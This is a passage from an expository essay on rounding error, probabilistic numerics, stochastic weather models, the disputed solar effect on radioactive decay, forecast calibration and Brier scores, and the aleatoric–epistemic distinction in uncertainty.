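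The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no finite binary form: it is 0.000110011001100…, with the pattern repeating forever, much as one third is 0.333… in decimals. The computer cut the pattern off, which made its value for a tenth too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds behind, so the radar searched for the Scud 687 metres from the right place.

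The error did not arise by chance. GAO's table shows it growing in proportion to the running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.0275 seconds after eight. Any other Patriot with the same software would have had the same error after the same time, and restarting the system, which took about a minute, would have reset the error to zero.

The error was therefore predictable. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area shifted by 20% after eight hours. Tracking fails when the shift reaches 50%, which would take about 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. Army officials corrected the software but didn't work out this limit, because they assumed nobody would run a battery for so long. They warned users about "very long run times" but didn't give a figure. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

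If each tenth of a second had instead carried an independent error of the same size, equally likely to be too long or too short, most of the errors would have cancelled. After 100 hours the total would typically have been about 0.0002 seconds, some 1,900 times smaller than the actual error.

### Treating rounding errors as random

In many calculations, rounding errors do largely cancel. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, use probability to explain why. Every time a computer adds or multiplies, it multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where δ is a small error no larger than a limit u. If n such errors all have the same sign, the total can reach about nu. Higham and Mary assume that the errors are independent random variables with an average of zero. They then prove that the total stays below about

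k√n u

with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−k²/2), which is 99.93% when k is 4.

The difference is large when computers use few digits, as they often do in machine learning. In half precision, u is about 0.0005. If a program multiplies 1,000 pairs of numbers and adds the products, the worst-case limit doesn't guarantee even one correct digit, but Higham and Mary observed errors of only around 1%. They also ran 5,000 such sums in a higher precision, with random numbers between 0 and 1, and only one error exceeded √n u. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing programs for graphics chips, also finds that growth with the square root of n fits observed errors far better than growth with n.

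It is harder to say what the 99.93% is a probability of. It can be the share of different calculations whose errors stay within the limit, or someone's credence that one calculation's error will, before she has checked it. It can't be the share of repetitions of one calculation, because repeating it with the same numbers on the same machine gives the same error. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) acknowledges that some numerical analysts thought the approach futile because rounding errors apparently don't behave like random variables. Higham and Mary quote the computer scientist William Kahan, who agreed that rounding errors are "neither random nor uncorrelated" but thought that a random model could still be useful.

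Higham and Mary found two situations in which it isn't. In one, a program adds the same number repeatedly. The numbers a computer can store are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, so in that range every addition rounds by the same amount in the same direction, and the errors accumulate as they did in the Patriot's clock. In the other, a program adds up 100 million products of numbers between 0 and 1. After about a million, the running total is so large that many of the new products are too small to change it, and the errors no longer average zero.

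Programmers can make the assumption true by adding randomness. **Stochastic rounding** to whole numbers turns 2.3 into 2 with probability 0.7 and into 3 with probability 0.3, so the average result is 2.3. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the resulting errors average zero whatever the earlier errors were. According to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), a square-root limit on the error then holds unconditionally, whereas for ordinary rounding it is still only a rule of thumb. The error can now differ from run to run, but only because the program draws random numbers.

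### Credences about settled answers

Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, propose that numerical programs should return a probability distribution for the exact answer along with their estimate. They argue that even when the problem is fully specified, the distribution represents missing information, because the program has done only part of an endless calculation.

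Hennig and colleagues' main example is the area under a curve. The trapezoid rule calculates the curve's height at several points, joins the points with straight lines and measures the area underneath. Hennig and colleagues begin with a probability distribution over possible curves, discard those that miss the calculated points, and find the areas under the rest. If the initial distribution favours jagged curves, the average of these areas is exactly the trapezoid rule's answer. Their standard deviation then measures how far off that answer might be.

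The accuracy of this standard deviation depends on the assumption about curves. The curve in the example is smoother than assumed, so the real error shrinks much faster than the standard deviation as the number of points grows, and the standard deviation is too large. Assuming very smooth curves largely fixes this. But when Hennig and colleagues applied that assumption to a jagged curve, the standard deviation was far too small.

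People can also have credences about a single mathematical fact. In 2025, the record calculation of pi reached 314 trillion decimal digits (Yee, *y-cruncher*). A reasonable person asked about the quadrillionth decimal digit, which is beyond that record, would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of one tenth, although the definition of pi already determines the digit.

The standard theory of credence forbids this, because it requires a credence of 1 in anything that follows logically from what a person already accepts, and every digit of pi follows from the definition. A bookmaker who had calculated the digit could offer you bets that were certain to lose you money, and de Finetti would call credences that allow this incoherent. Savage pointed out that someone who had to bet on a remote digit would need to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more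 than the prize. Hacking replied that the problem concerned logical consequences of every kind. Some philosophers keep the requirement as an ideal for perfect reasoners, and others weaken it to allow for people who are still working things out.

The credence of one tenth treats pi's digits as if someone had drawn them at random. In 1853 the English schoolmaster William Shanks published pi to 607 decimal places, calculated by hand. Samora (2026) relates in *The Afterlife of Pi* that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that only 44 of the digits were 7s, which raised the question of whether this was a property of pi or an ordinary fluctuation. Among 607 random digits, each digit would appear about 61 times on average, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The probability that at least one of the ten would appear 44 times or fewer is roughly 11%, so the shortage was not very surprising.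 But part of it came from Shanks's errors, since nearly all his digits from the 528th place on were wrong, and the correct digits contain 50 sevens.

Mathematicians have used similar reasoning about pi's irrationality exponent, which measures how closely fractions can approximate a number. An exponent of 2 means, roughly, that the best fractions p/q miss the number by about 1/q². Almost all real numbers have an exponent of 2, so it was reasonable to expect the same of pi, though there are exceptions such as Cahen's constant, which has an exponent of 3. *Irrationality exponent of π* (Cook, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proved that pi's exponent is 2. The proof changed only what people had reason to believe about the exponent, which was always 2.

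### Random terms in weather models

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the average wind, temperature and humidity in each. Many clouds are smaller than a box, yet they carry heat and moisture upwards, so modellers add a formula, called a **parameterisation**, that estimates their combined effect from the averages. It works well when each box contains many clouds, because their differences average out. Berner, Achatz and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Parameterization*, explain that the differences stop averaging out as faster computers allow smaller boxes with only a few clouds in each. Many forecasting centres therefore add random terms. One common scheme randomly perturbs the total effect of clouds, radiation, turbulence and similar processes, with perturbations that vary gradually across space and time.

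Many arrangements of clouds are compatible with the same averages, and the random terms partly represent not knowing which one is present. As with the baker's system, using probabilities doesn't imply that clouds are undetermined.

The random terms also compensate for faults in the model. Forecasters run a model many times with small differences to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble, and in most ensembles the actual weather falls outside the range of forecasts too often. According to Berner and colleagues, modellers typically increase the size of the random terms until the ensemble is wide enough. That size reflects how wrong past forecasts were, so it is not a measure of chance in the atmosphere. *Stochastic parameterisation* (2024) similarly describes the main advantage of random terms for weather forecasting as quantifying the uncertainty that comes from model error.

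Random terms can do more than widen the range of a forecast. In one climate model, sea surface temperatures in part of the tropical Pacific varied far too much over periods of two to four years, and adding random terms markedly reduced the variation. Random terms can also shift averages, since a little extra humidity is more likely to set off a storm than a little less humidity is to prevent one. But in seasonal forecasts of Pacific temperatures, they reduced the average error by less than a finer grid did. As with the 100 atoms, part of the error came from the coarseness of the calculation.

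Treating an error as noise works badly when the error is always the same. Smyl stresses that model error is often "structured" and far from the bell curve that scientists usually assume for noise. If a model is always one degree too warm in a certain valley, adding random terms that are as often positive as negative may widen its forecasts and make them more likely to include the right temperature, but the simple remedy is to subtract a degree.

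### An error mistaken for physics

Jenkins, Fischbach and colleagues (2008) probably mistook an instrument error for a change in the chance of radioactive decay. In *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance*, they examined old measurements of silicon-32 from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and of radium-226 from the PTB, Germany's national measurement institute. Both sets of counts rose and fell once a year by about 0.3%, and were higher when the Earth was nearer the Sun. They suggested that neutrinos from the Sun, or an unknown field, were altering the decay rates.

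Jenkins and colleagues calculated a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ that the match between the silicon counts and the Earth's distance from the Sun was a coincidence, and 2 × 10⁻²⁴⁶ for radium. The radium calculation used averages of five neighbouring measurements, so successive points shared most of their data and were not independent, which weakens the radium figure. More importantly, ruling out coincidence does not rule out other causes that follow a yearly cycle, such as temperature and humidity. A detector that responds to them will also produce counts that match the Earth's distance from the Sun. Jenkins and colleagues thought this unlikely because the two laboratories have different climates, and because the silicon figures were ratios to another isotope in the same detector, which should have cancelled most instrument effects.

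Within months, *Evidence against correlations between nuclear decay rates and Earth-Sun distance* (2008) found no yearly variation in six other isotopes. Counts of europium-154 and radium-226 did vary over the year, but the variation disappeared when the researchers divided one by the other, which suggests that the detector was affecting both. A separate analysis found no effect in the power from the plutonium generator on the Cassini spacecraft, whose distance from the Sun changed far more than the Earth's does. Supporters were still arguing for the effect in *The Case for a Solar Influence on Certain Nuclear Decay Rates* (2013).

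Pommé, Stroh and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants*, then collected more than 60 measurement series from 14 laboratories, some covering four decades. They fitted an exponential curve to each series, averaged the deviations from the curve for each part of the year, and measured the size and timing of any yearly wave. In the PTB's radium data from 1983 to 1998, the wave was 0.083% either side of the average and peaked about a month after the Earth's closest approach to the Sun. After the PTB replaced the electrometer that measured the current from its detector, the wave shrank to 0.016% and peaked in September.

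The most telling results came from Belgium, where researchers measured a single source containing americium-241 and europium-152 with eight detectors. The yearly wave was 0.167% for americium and 0.161% for europium in one detector, but 0.024% and 0.006% in another. The two isotopes decay in different ways, and if the Sun were changing their decay rates, the size of the wave should not depend on the detector. The most stable measurements limited any yearly wave to between 0.0006% and 0.008%. Physics World's *Radioactive decay of manganese-54 is not affected by the seasons, says physicist* reports that, in the same year, Mark Silverman found no yearly variation in manganese-54 to within one part in 10,000.

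Pommé and colleagues don't know exactly what disturbed the PTB's old detector. Radon levels in the laboratory's air, measured years later, rise and fall almost in step with the old wave, about two days apart. They call the match remarkable but don't claim radon was the cause.

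## Calibration error compared with the spread of outcomes

Physicists calibrate a radiation detector by comparing its readings with the known strength of a source and correcting for the difference. Modellers calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until it fits the data, as the physicist with the ten-step program did when she settled on a half-life of 62.1 minutes. NOAA (2026), the US weather agency, also uses "calibrate" for adjusting each of its weather models to recent observations before combining them.

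A forecaster is **calibrated** if events happen about as often as she predicts. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and on about 20% of the days she gives a 20% chance. Her **calibration error** is the gap between the probability she gives and how often the event happens. If it rains on only 60% of her 70% days, the error is ten percentage points. People often plot the frequencies against the probabilities in a **reliability diagram**, where a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

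One dry day can't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, so measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Because the measurement only compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened, it doesn't require the events to have physical chances.

### The two parts of a forecast's error

Even a calibrated forecast of a 70% chance of rain differs from the outcome every time, because each day is either wet or dry. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the squared error of a forecast f is (1 − f)² when it rains and f² when it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is the **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong.

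If it rains with probability p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the square of the calibration error. The second is the **spread of outcomes**, the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, which remains even if the forecast equals p.

Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and it rains on 60% of such days. The wet days contribute 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054 to the score and the dry days 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.196, for a total of 0.25. The formula splits this into 0.01 for calibration error and 0.24 for spread. If the forecaster had said 0.6 instead, her score would have improved only from 0.25 to 0.24, and no other single forecast for all those days would have done better.

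A forecaster who believes 0.7 is right will expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, but will do worse. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) equates a person's uncertainty with the loss she expects if she acts as well as possible on her own beliefs, and warns that this expected loss does not show how well those beliefs match reality.

Another common score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It punishes false certainty without limit, since someone who gave rain a probability of 0 gets an infinite score if it rains. Its expected value also has two parts:

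[p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))] + [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The first bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. The second is the entropy of the event, which replaces the variance as the measure of spread. For a forecast of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.6, the expected score is 0.696, of which 0.023 is calibration error and 0.673 is spread. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends this kind of split to events with any finite number of outcomes and to every strictly proper score, meaning one that gives a forecaster her best expected result only if she states her real credence.

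The algebra is the same whatever p describes. If p is a radium atom's chance of decaying, the spread comes from physical chance. If p is the frequency of rain on days that a forecaster treated alike, the spread may come entirely from differences she didn't notice between those days.

### Sorting the days

A forecaster who notices such differences can sort the days into groups and give each group its own probability. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, building on earlier work by Frederick Sanders, showed how this affects the Brier score:

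Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

**Reliability** is the average squared calibration error, so despite its name, a smaller value is better. **Uncertainty** is the variance of the event over all the days, which is also the score of someone who forecasts the overall frequency of rain every day. **Resolution** is the average squared distance between the frequency of rain in each group and the overall frequency. It is large if the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones well.

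Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability of rain on 40 days and 10% on another 60. It rains on 28 of the 40 and 12 of the 60, which is 70% and 20%. Both forecasts are off by ten percentage points, so reliability is 0.01. It rains on 40% of all the days, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2², or 0.06. Her Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.19. Someone who said 40% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but scored worse, at 0.24.

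Murphy's "uncertainty" depends only on how often it rained in the record. It would be 0.24 wherever it rains on 40% of days, even if the rain followed a published timetable. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example of how knowledge reduces the part of the score that remains after calibration. Suppose rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, so that the probability of rain is 90% after a dry day followed by a wet one, and the probability of a dry day is 90% after two wet ones. A forecaster who has noticed this can put these two kinds of day in separate groups, and the spread of outcomes within each group is only 0.09.

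Throwing such knowledge away can also improve calibration. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, studied programs that give probabilities to the possible contents of a picture, such as "cat" or "ship". He tested a correction that sorts the probabilities for each label into ranges and replaces each one with the observed frequency for its range. On a standard picture set with ten labels, the correction cut the average calibration error, in the squared form that Murphy used, to a seventh of its original size. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of pictures labelled wrongly from 4.9% to 11%. The corrected probabilities for one picture didn't have to add up to 1, and Resin found that under a stricter definition of calibration that considers all the labels together, the correction no longer looked good even on calibration.

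### A determined sequence and an undetermined one

In a hypothetical place, it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A second sequence consists of measurements on silver atoms in an equal superposition of spin up and spin down, where each atom has a probability of one half of going up. Two forecasters know nothing about either sequence. One always forecasts 0.5 and the other always forecasts 0.6. Over a long series, their scores are as follows.

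| Sequence | Forecast | Squared calibration error | Spread | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alternating rain | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Atoms, up or down | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Atoms, up or down | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The forecast of 0.6 is equally wrong for the rain and the atoms, and both have a spread of 0.25. So neither the forecast's calibration nor the spread of outcomes can be used to tell whether a sequence is determined.

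The two sequences differ in what a better-informed forecaster could achieve. Someone who knew about the alternation would give a probability of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, and would get a perfect score of 0. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nobody can expect to score below 0.25 on the atoms. Bohmian mechanics implies the same limit even though it is deterministic, so a score that nobody could beat would not prove that the outcomes were undetermined.

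A third forecaster gives rain a probability of 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. She is badly calibrated, because it always rains on her 75% days and never on her 25% days. Yet her score is 0.25², or 0.0625, a quarter of the score of the calibrated forecaster who always says 0.5. Anyone who noticed her mistake could correct it by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%, but no adjustment would turn a constant 0.5 into a useful forecast.

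Successful prediction is better evidence than calibration. If each result had a chance of one half, someone who announced 20 results in advance would get them all right only about once in a million attempts. Getting all 20 right would therefore be strong evidence that the chances were not one half when the predictions were made. Failure to predict a sequence is much weaker evidence that it is undetermined because, as Jaynes argued, there may be a rule that nobody has found.

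### Why a perfect forecaster can look miscalibrated

The scores in the table are long-run averages. In a short record, even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will seem to have a calibration error. If she gives 70% to 100 independent events, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. In about a third of such records, the frequency will be at least 5 points from 70%. With 20 forecasts the standard deviation is about 10 points, and with 10,000 it is less than half a point.

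These figures assume that the events are independent, which weather events often aren't. One storm can wet a thousand rain gauges on the same afternoon, so a thousand forecasts for that afternoon may provide little more evidence than one. A careful analyst therefore estimates the margin of error by treating each day, rather than each forecast, as one observation.

The way a forecaster calculates her probabilities can also produce a calibration error. Weather services often take the share of an ensemble's runs that have rain as the probability of rain. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) warns that with too few runs, these probabilities can be unreliable even if the runs are consistent with the truth. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% on half of all days and 70% on the other half, and each of ten runs gives rain with exactly the right chance. Occasionally all ten runs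 will give rain, nearly always on a 70% day. The forecast probability is then 100%, but it rains on only about 70% of those days. This 30-point error comes entirely from the small number of runs, and using a thousand runs would nearly eliminate it. *Consideration of Probability*, in the user guide of the European weather centre ECMWF, suggests that when every run has rain, a probability such as 98% or 99% may be more suitable than 100%.

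### How well calibrated weather forecasts are

Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, tested forecasts for the United States on 228 days of 2025. He trained a small neural network to combine six hourly probabilities into one for the whole six hours. At 12 hours ahead, when the network gave a 90% probability of at least a quarter of a millimetre of rain, that much fell about 90% of the time. For light and moderate rain, the observed frequency was within a percentage point or two of nearly every probability the network gave.

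Hamill compared the network with a simpler method that used the same hourly forecasts but treated the hours as independent. When the simpler method gave a 90% probability of rain, rain followed only about 77% of the time at 12 hours and 71% at 48 hours. Its probabilities were too high because wet hours tend to occur together. If each of six hours has a 30% probability of rain and the hours are independent, the probability of at least one wet hour is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If the hours are always all wet or all dry, it is 30%.

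The two methods were almost equally good at ranking situations by how likely rain was, so nearly all the difference between them was in calibration. Both forecast the same weather from the same hourly probabilities, although the network also had other information, such as the season, the terrain and how patchy the forecast rain was. The simpler method's calibration error came from a false assumption in a calculation, so it was an approximation error and not a sign of extra randomness in the atmosphere.

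The network did less well with heavy rain. At 48 hours, at least 10 millimetres fell 55% of the time when the network gave it a 50% probability, and 88% of the time when it gave 80%. Hamill estimated the sampling error by resampling whole days and found that it was too small to explain these gaps.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the US National Hurricane Center's probabilities of storm formation in 2025 were generally well calibrated two days ahead, but that the lower probabilities were somewhat too low seven days ahead. According to *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025), NOAA's 24-hour forecasts of solar flares were generally well calibrated, but flares given an 80% probability three days ahead happened only 60% of the time. For the strongest flares, the forecasts were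 overconfident at every lead time.

The way researchers count missing forecasts can affect the measured error. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected almost 13 million American rain forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's average forecast for the next day was 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. But the Service's website didn't display probabilities of 0% and seldom displayed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted every missing probability as 0%. Some of the 1.7-point shortfall may therefore come from 10% forecasts that were counted as 0%. Comparing averages is also a much weaker test than checking calibration, because forecasts that are too high on some days and too low on others can have the right average.

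None of these records shows that the forecast probabilities were physical chances. If it rains on 22% of days in some town, a forecaster who says 22% every day is calibrated. Another calibrated forecaster may say 90% for a particular day. If rain that day had a physical chance, at most one of the two forecasts matched it, and a third forecaster with better measurements might have said 99% and also been calibrated.

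### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster with coherent credences must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. He assumed that she forecasts each day for the next and learns each result before forecasting again.

The proof depends on the difference between each day's result (1 or 0) and her forecast. Given what she knows when she makes the forecast, she expects this difference to be zero on average, since otherwise she would have given a different probability. Earlier differences don't help her predict the next one, because she has already taken them into account. The differences therefore tend to cancel, much as the deviations of independent atoms do, and she assigns probability 1 to their average tending to zero. The same is true of her 70% days alone, or of any other infinite selection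 of days, provided that she decides whether to include each day before she knows its result.

Dawid found this conclusion disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. On at least 80 of 100 days, the maximum is above her number. By her own credences, the probability of this was about 6 in 10 billion. She may have raised her numbers along the way, but she must still be certain that her forecasts from now on will be calibrated in the long run. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so coherence requires her to give a probability of zero to something common. Dawid concluded that she should treat her own credences as tentatively as she would a statistical program, and revise them if they fail a test she chose in advance, even though this is incoherent.

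The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, did not think the forecaster's certainty was unreasonable, because it concerns the infinitely distant future and no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. The theorem also assumes that she has decided in advance how she would respond to every possible discovery, which no human being can do. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster who doesn't learn the results of a set of exchangeable events as she goes along expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Someone who answers a hundred quiz questions with 70% confidence in each, but suspects she may be overconfident in general, doesn't regard the correctness of her answers as independent, because learning that one was wrong would make her less sure of the others.

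In Dawid's theorem, the forecaster herself is certain that she will be calibrated. Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd day and on no even day. Her beliefs are coherent and she expects a perfect record, but in most places she would be wrong within a week. A forecaster's expectation of being calibrated is therefore not evidence that her probabilities match physical chances.

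The theorem does connect credences with chances when the results come from a process with real chances and the forecaster's starting credences take the right process seriously as a possibility. Under mild conditions, her forecasts then approach the chances and her record will in fact be calibrated. But a calibrated record doesn't imply that her forecasts approach the chances. Suppose she uses the counting rule from the urn example, which adds 1 to the number of wet days so far and divides by the total number of days plus 2. In the town with alternating rain, her forecasts approach one half and it rains on half the days. She is calibrated, although her model, in which each day has the same independent chance of rain, is wrong.

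Checking calibration on selected days, as Dawid proposes, is a stricter test. On days that follow a wet day, the forecaster gives about a 50% chance of rain, but it never rains. The silver atoms would pass the same test, since about half the atoms that follow an "up" also go up. So would the output of a good random number program such as the Mersenne Twister, even though its rule fixes every number in advance. The test exposes a hidden rule only if the tester thinks of a selection that reveals it.

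### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Dawid's forecaster expects to be calibrated, but she may not be. An opponent called Nature, who sees each forecast before choosing the weather, could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985) showed that any forecasting rule would also be miscalibrated for some random process in which the chance of rain each day depends on the forecast and differs from it.

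Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that if the forecaster is allowed to randomise, she can bring her probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever Nature does. Nature may know her method and all the earlier results, but must choose each day's weather without seeing the random draw that decides that day's forecast.

In a simple method of this kind, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each. Suppose that so far it has rained on two more of her 40% days than forecast, and on three fewer of her 50% days. She then says 40% with probability 3/5 and 50% with probability 2/5. Rain tends to increase the surplus on the 40% days and reduce the deficit on the 50% days, and a dry day tends to do the opposite.

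The odds make the harm and the repair nearly cancel. Each is the expected change multiplied by the size of the existing error. If it rains, the harm is 2 × 3/5 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the repair is 3 × 2/5 × 0.5 = 0.60. If it stays dry, the harm is 0.60 and the repair is 0.48. The difference is 0.12 either way, so Nature gains nothing by choosing one over the other. A finer scale of probabilities makes the difference smaller. The forecaster can always find two neighbouring probabilities like these, or one whose tally is exactly right, because her 0% days can't have too few wet days and her 100% days can't have too many.

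According to Gupta and Ramdas's *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), the error of such methods above a small fixed tolerance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts would cut that excess to about a tenth.

The method uses no information about clouds, pressure or wind, and it works equally well on alternating rain, silver atoms and an enemy's choices. A calibrated record therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster has found the chances, that chances exist, or even that she knows anything about the weather. She could also pass Dawid's test on the days after a wet day by tallying them separately from the others. In the town with alternating rain, she would then learn to give a probability near 0% after a wet day and near 100% after a dry one. Calibration would require skill in that case, but only because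 the tester had pointed out the relevant pattern.

Foster and Hart conclude that it is better to judge experts by their Brier score than by calibration alone, since the Brier score also rewards good sorting. They also offer a way to get calibration without losing the sorting, which is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days forecast at 70% so far, the new forecast is 40%. Whatever the weather, this lowers the Brier score by at least the squared calibration error of the original forecasts, minus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer.

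A coherent forecaster can't follow this advice, because by Dawid's theorem she is already certain that 70% of her 70% days will turn out wet. Refusing does her no harm if she is right, but if she is wrong, a rival who knows only her forecasts and the results can beat her. The rival is still working with her groups of days, though, and the outcomes within each group are just as spread out. To reduce that spread, he would have to learn something that distinguishes one of her 70% days from another.

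## When uncertainty counts as reducible

A forecaster can reduce her uncertainty by discovering how the days she gives a 70% chance differ from one another. Engineers and machine-learning researchers classify uncertainty by whether such a reduction is possible. They call it **epistemic**, from the Greek word for knowledge, if more information would reduce it, and **aleatoric** or "aleatory", from the Latin word for dice, if nothing would. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that can each be answered "head" or "tail". Uncertainty about how a coin will land is aleatoric, while uncertainty about what the Swahili word "kichwa" means is epistemic, because anyone can look it up (it means head).

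Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't correspond exactly to chance and ignorance. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, come close to equating them when they describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure an engineer is studying, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the engineer. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) attributes aleatory uncertainty to intrinsic randomness that would remain "even under perfect knowledge". The coin toss, the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, doesn't fit these descriptions, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an exception for Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which could predict every toss.

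### A disease that looks random

Suppose a disease strikes every carrier of a certain gene and nobody else, and that 10% of people carry the gene. A statistician who has never heard of the gene builds a model from records of people's age, sex and weight, none of which is related to it. Her best forecast is 10% for everyone, and the variance of the outcome is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A million more records would give her a more precise estimate of the 10%, but the variance would still be 0.09, so she would call this uncertainty aleatoric.

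If she adds the results of a genetic test, the model gives every carrier a probability of 100% and everyone else 0%, and the variance falls to 0. Family history is less informative and would remove only part of the variance. Suppose one person in five has a relative with the disease, and 40% of those people carry the gene, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. Family history alone would then cut the average variance to 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.0244, or about 0.068.

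Only the information in the model changes, while the disease stays the same. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of getting a second disease, which strikes when a particular radioactive atom in their body decays. The statistician's first model would give a variance of 0.09 for that disease too, just as the alternating rain and the silver atoms had the same spread.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) avoids the problem by defining aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded variables, and epistemic uncertainty as the rest. The uncertainty about a fair die is then all aleatoric if nobody measures the throw, but the aleatoric part disappears if somebody measures every relevant physical quantity. The definition is clear, but it makes aleatoric uncertainty depend on what people have recorded.

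Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding variables generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a more complicated model needs more data. If the statistician has records of only 20 people, about two of them will be carriers, so she will have to estimate how often carriers fall ill from about two people.

### The modeller's choice

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept that the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if she sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if she doesn't. Two engineers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

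The classification can also change over time. An engineer designing a building can't test concrete that nobody has mixed yet, so she treats the variation in its strength as aleatory. Once the building is standing, she can drill out samples, and her uncertainty about its concrete becomes epistemic. The review *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) applies the same argument to chatbots. A chatbot that doesn't know what a user wants can ask, so its uncertainty is reducible until it stops asking. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce.

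A modeller can choose whether to look for a gene, but her choice doesn't affect whether the gene exists. If quantum outcomes are undetermined, no model will let her predict when a radium atom will decay. Some uncertainty may therefore be irreducible for everyone, but calling an uncertainty aleatoric doesn't show that nobody could reduce it. Even uncertainty that is irreducible for everyone might come from ignorance, as it does in Bohmian mechanics.

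### Conflicting definitions and poor estimates

Researchers who want numbers often use a model that considers several possible values θ for the probability of an event and gives each a weight. The variance of the outcome then has two parts:

total variance = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The variance of a coin toss can be split into a part that would remain if we knew the coin's bias, usually called aleatoric, and a part that comes from not knowing it, usually called epistemic. For a coin that is certainly fair, the total variance of 0.25 is all aleatoric. For a coin that could equally well have any bias, the total is also 0.25, but 0.167 is aleatoric and 0.083 is epistemic. Both forecasts are 50%, but the split shows that tossing the coin a few times would improve only the forecast for the second coin.

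Now suppose that a doctor knows about the gene but hasn't tested her patient. She is 10% confident that he is certain to fall ill and 90% confident that he is certain not to. The aleatoric part of the variance is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.09. So the doctor calls all the uncertainty epistemic, while the statistician calls all of it aleatoric, even though both give the patient a 10% probability of falling ill.

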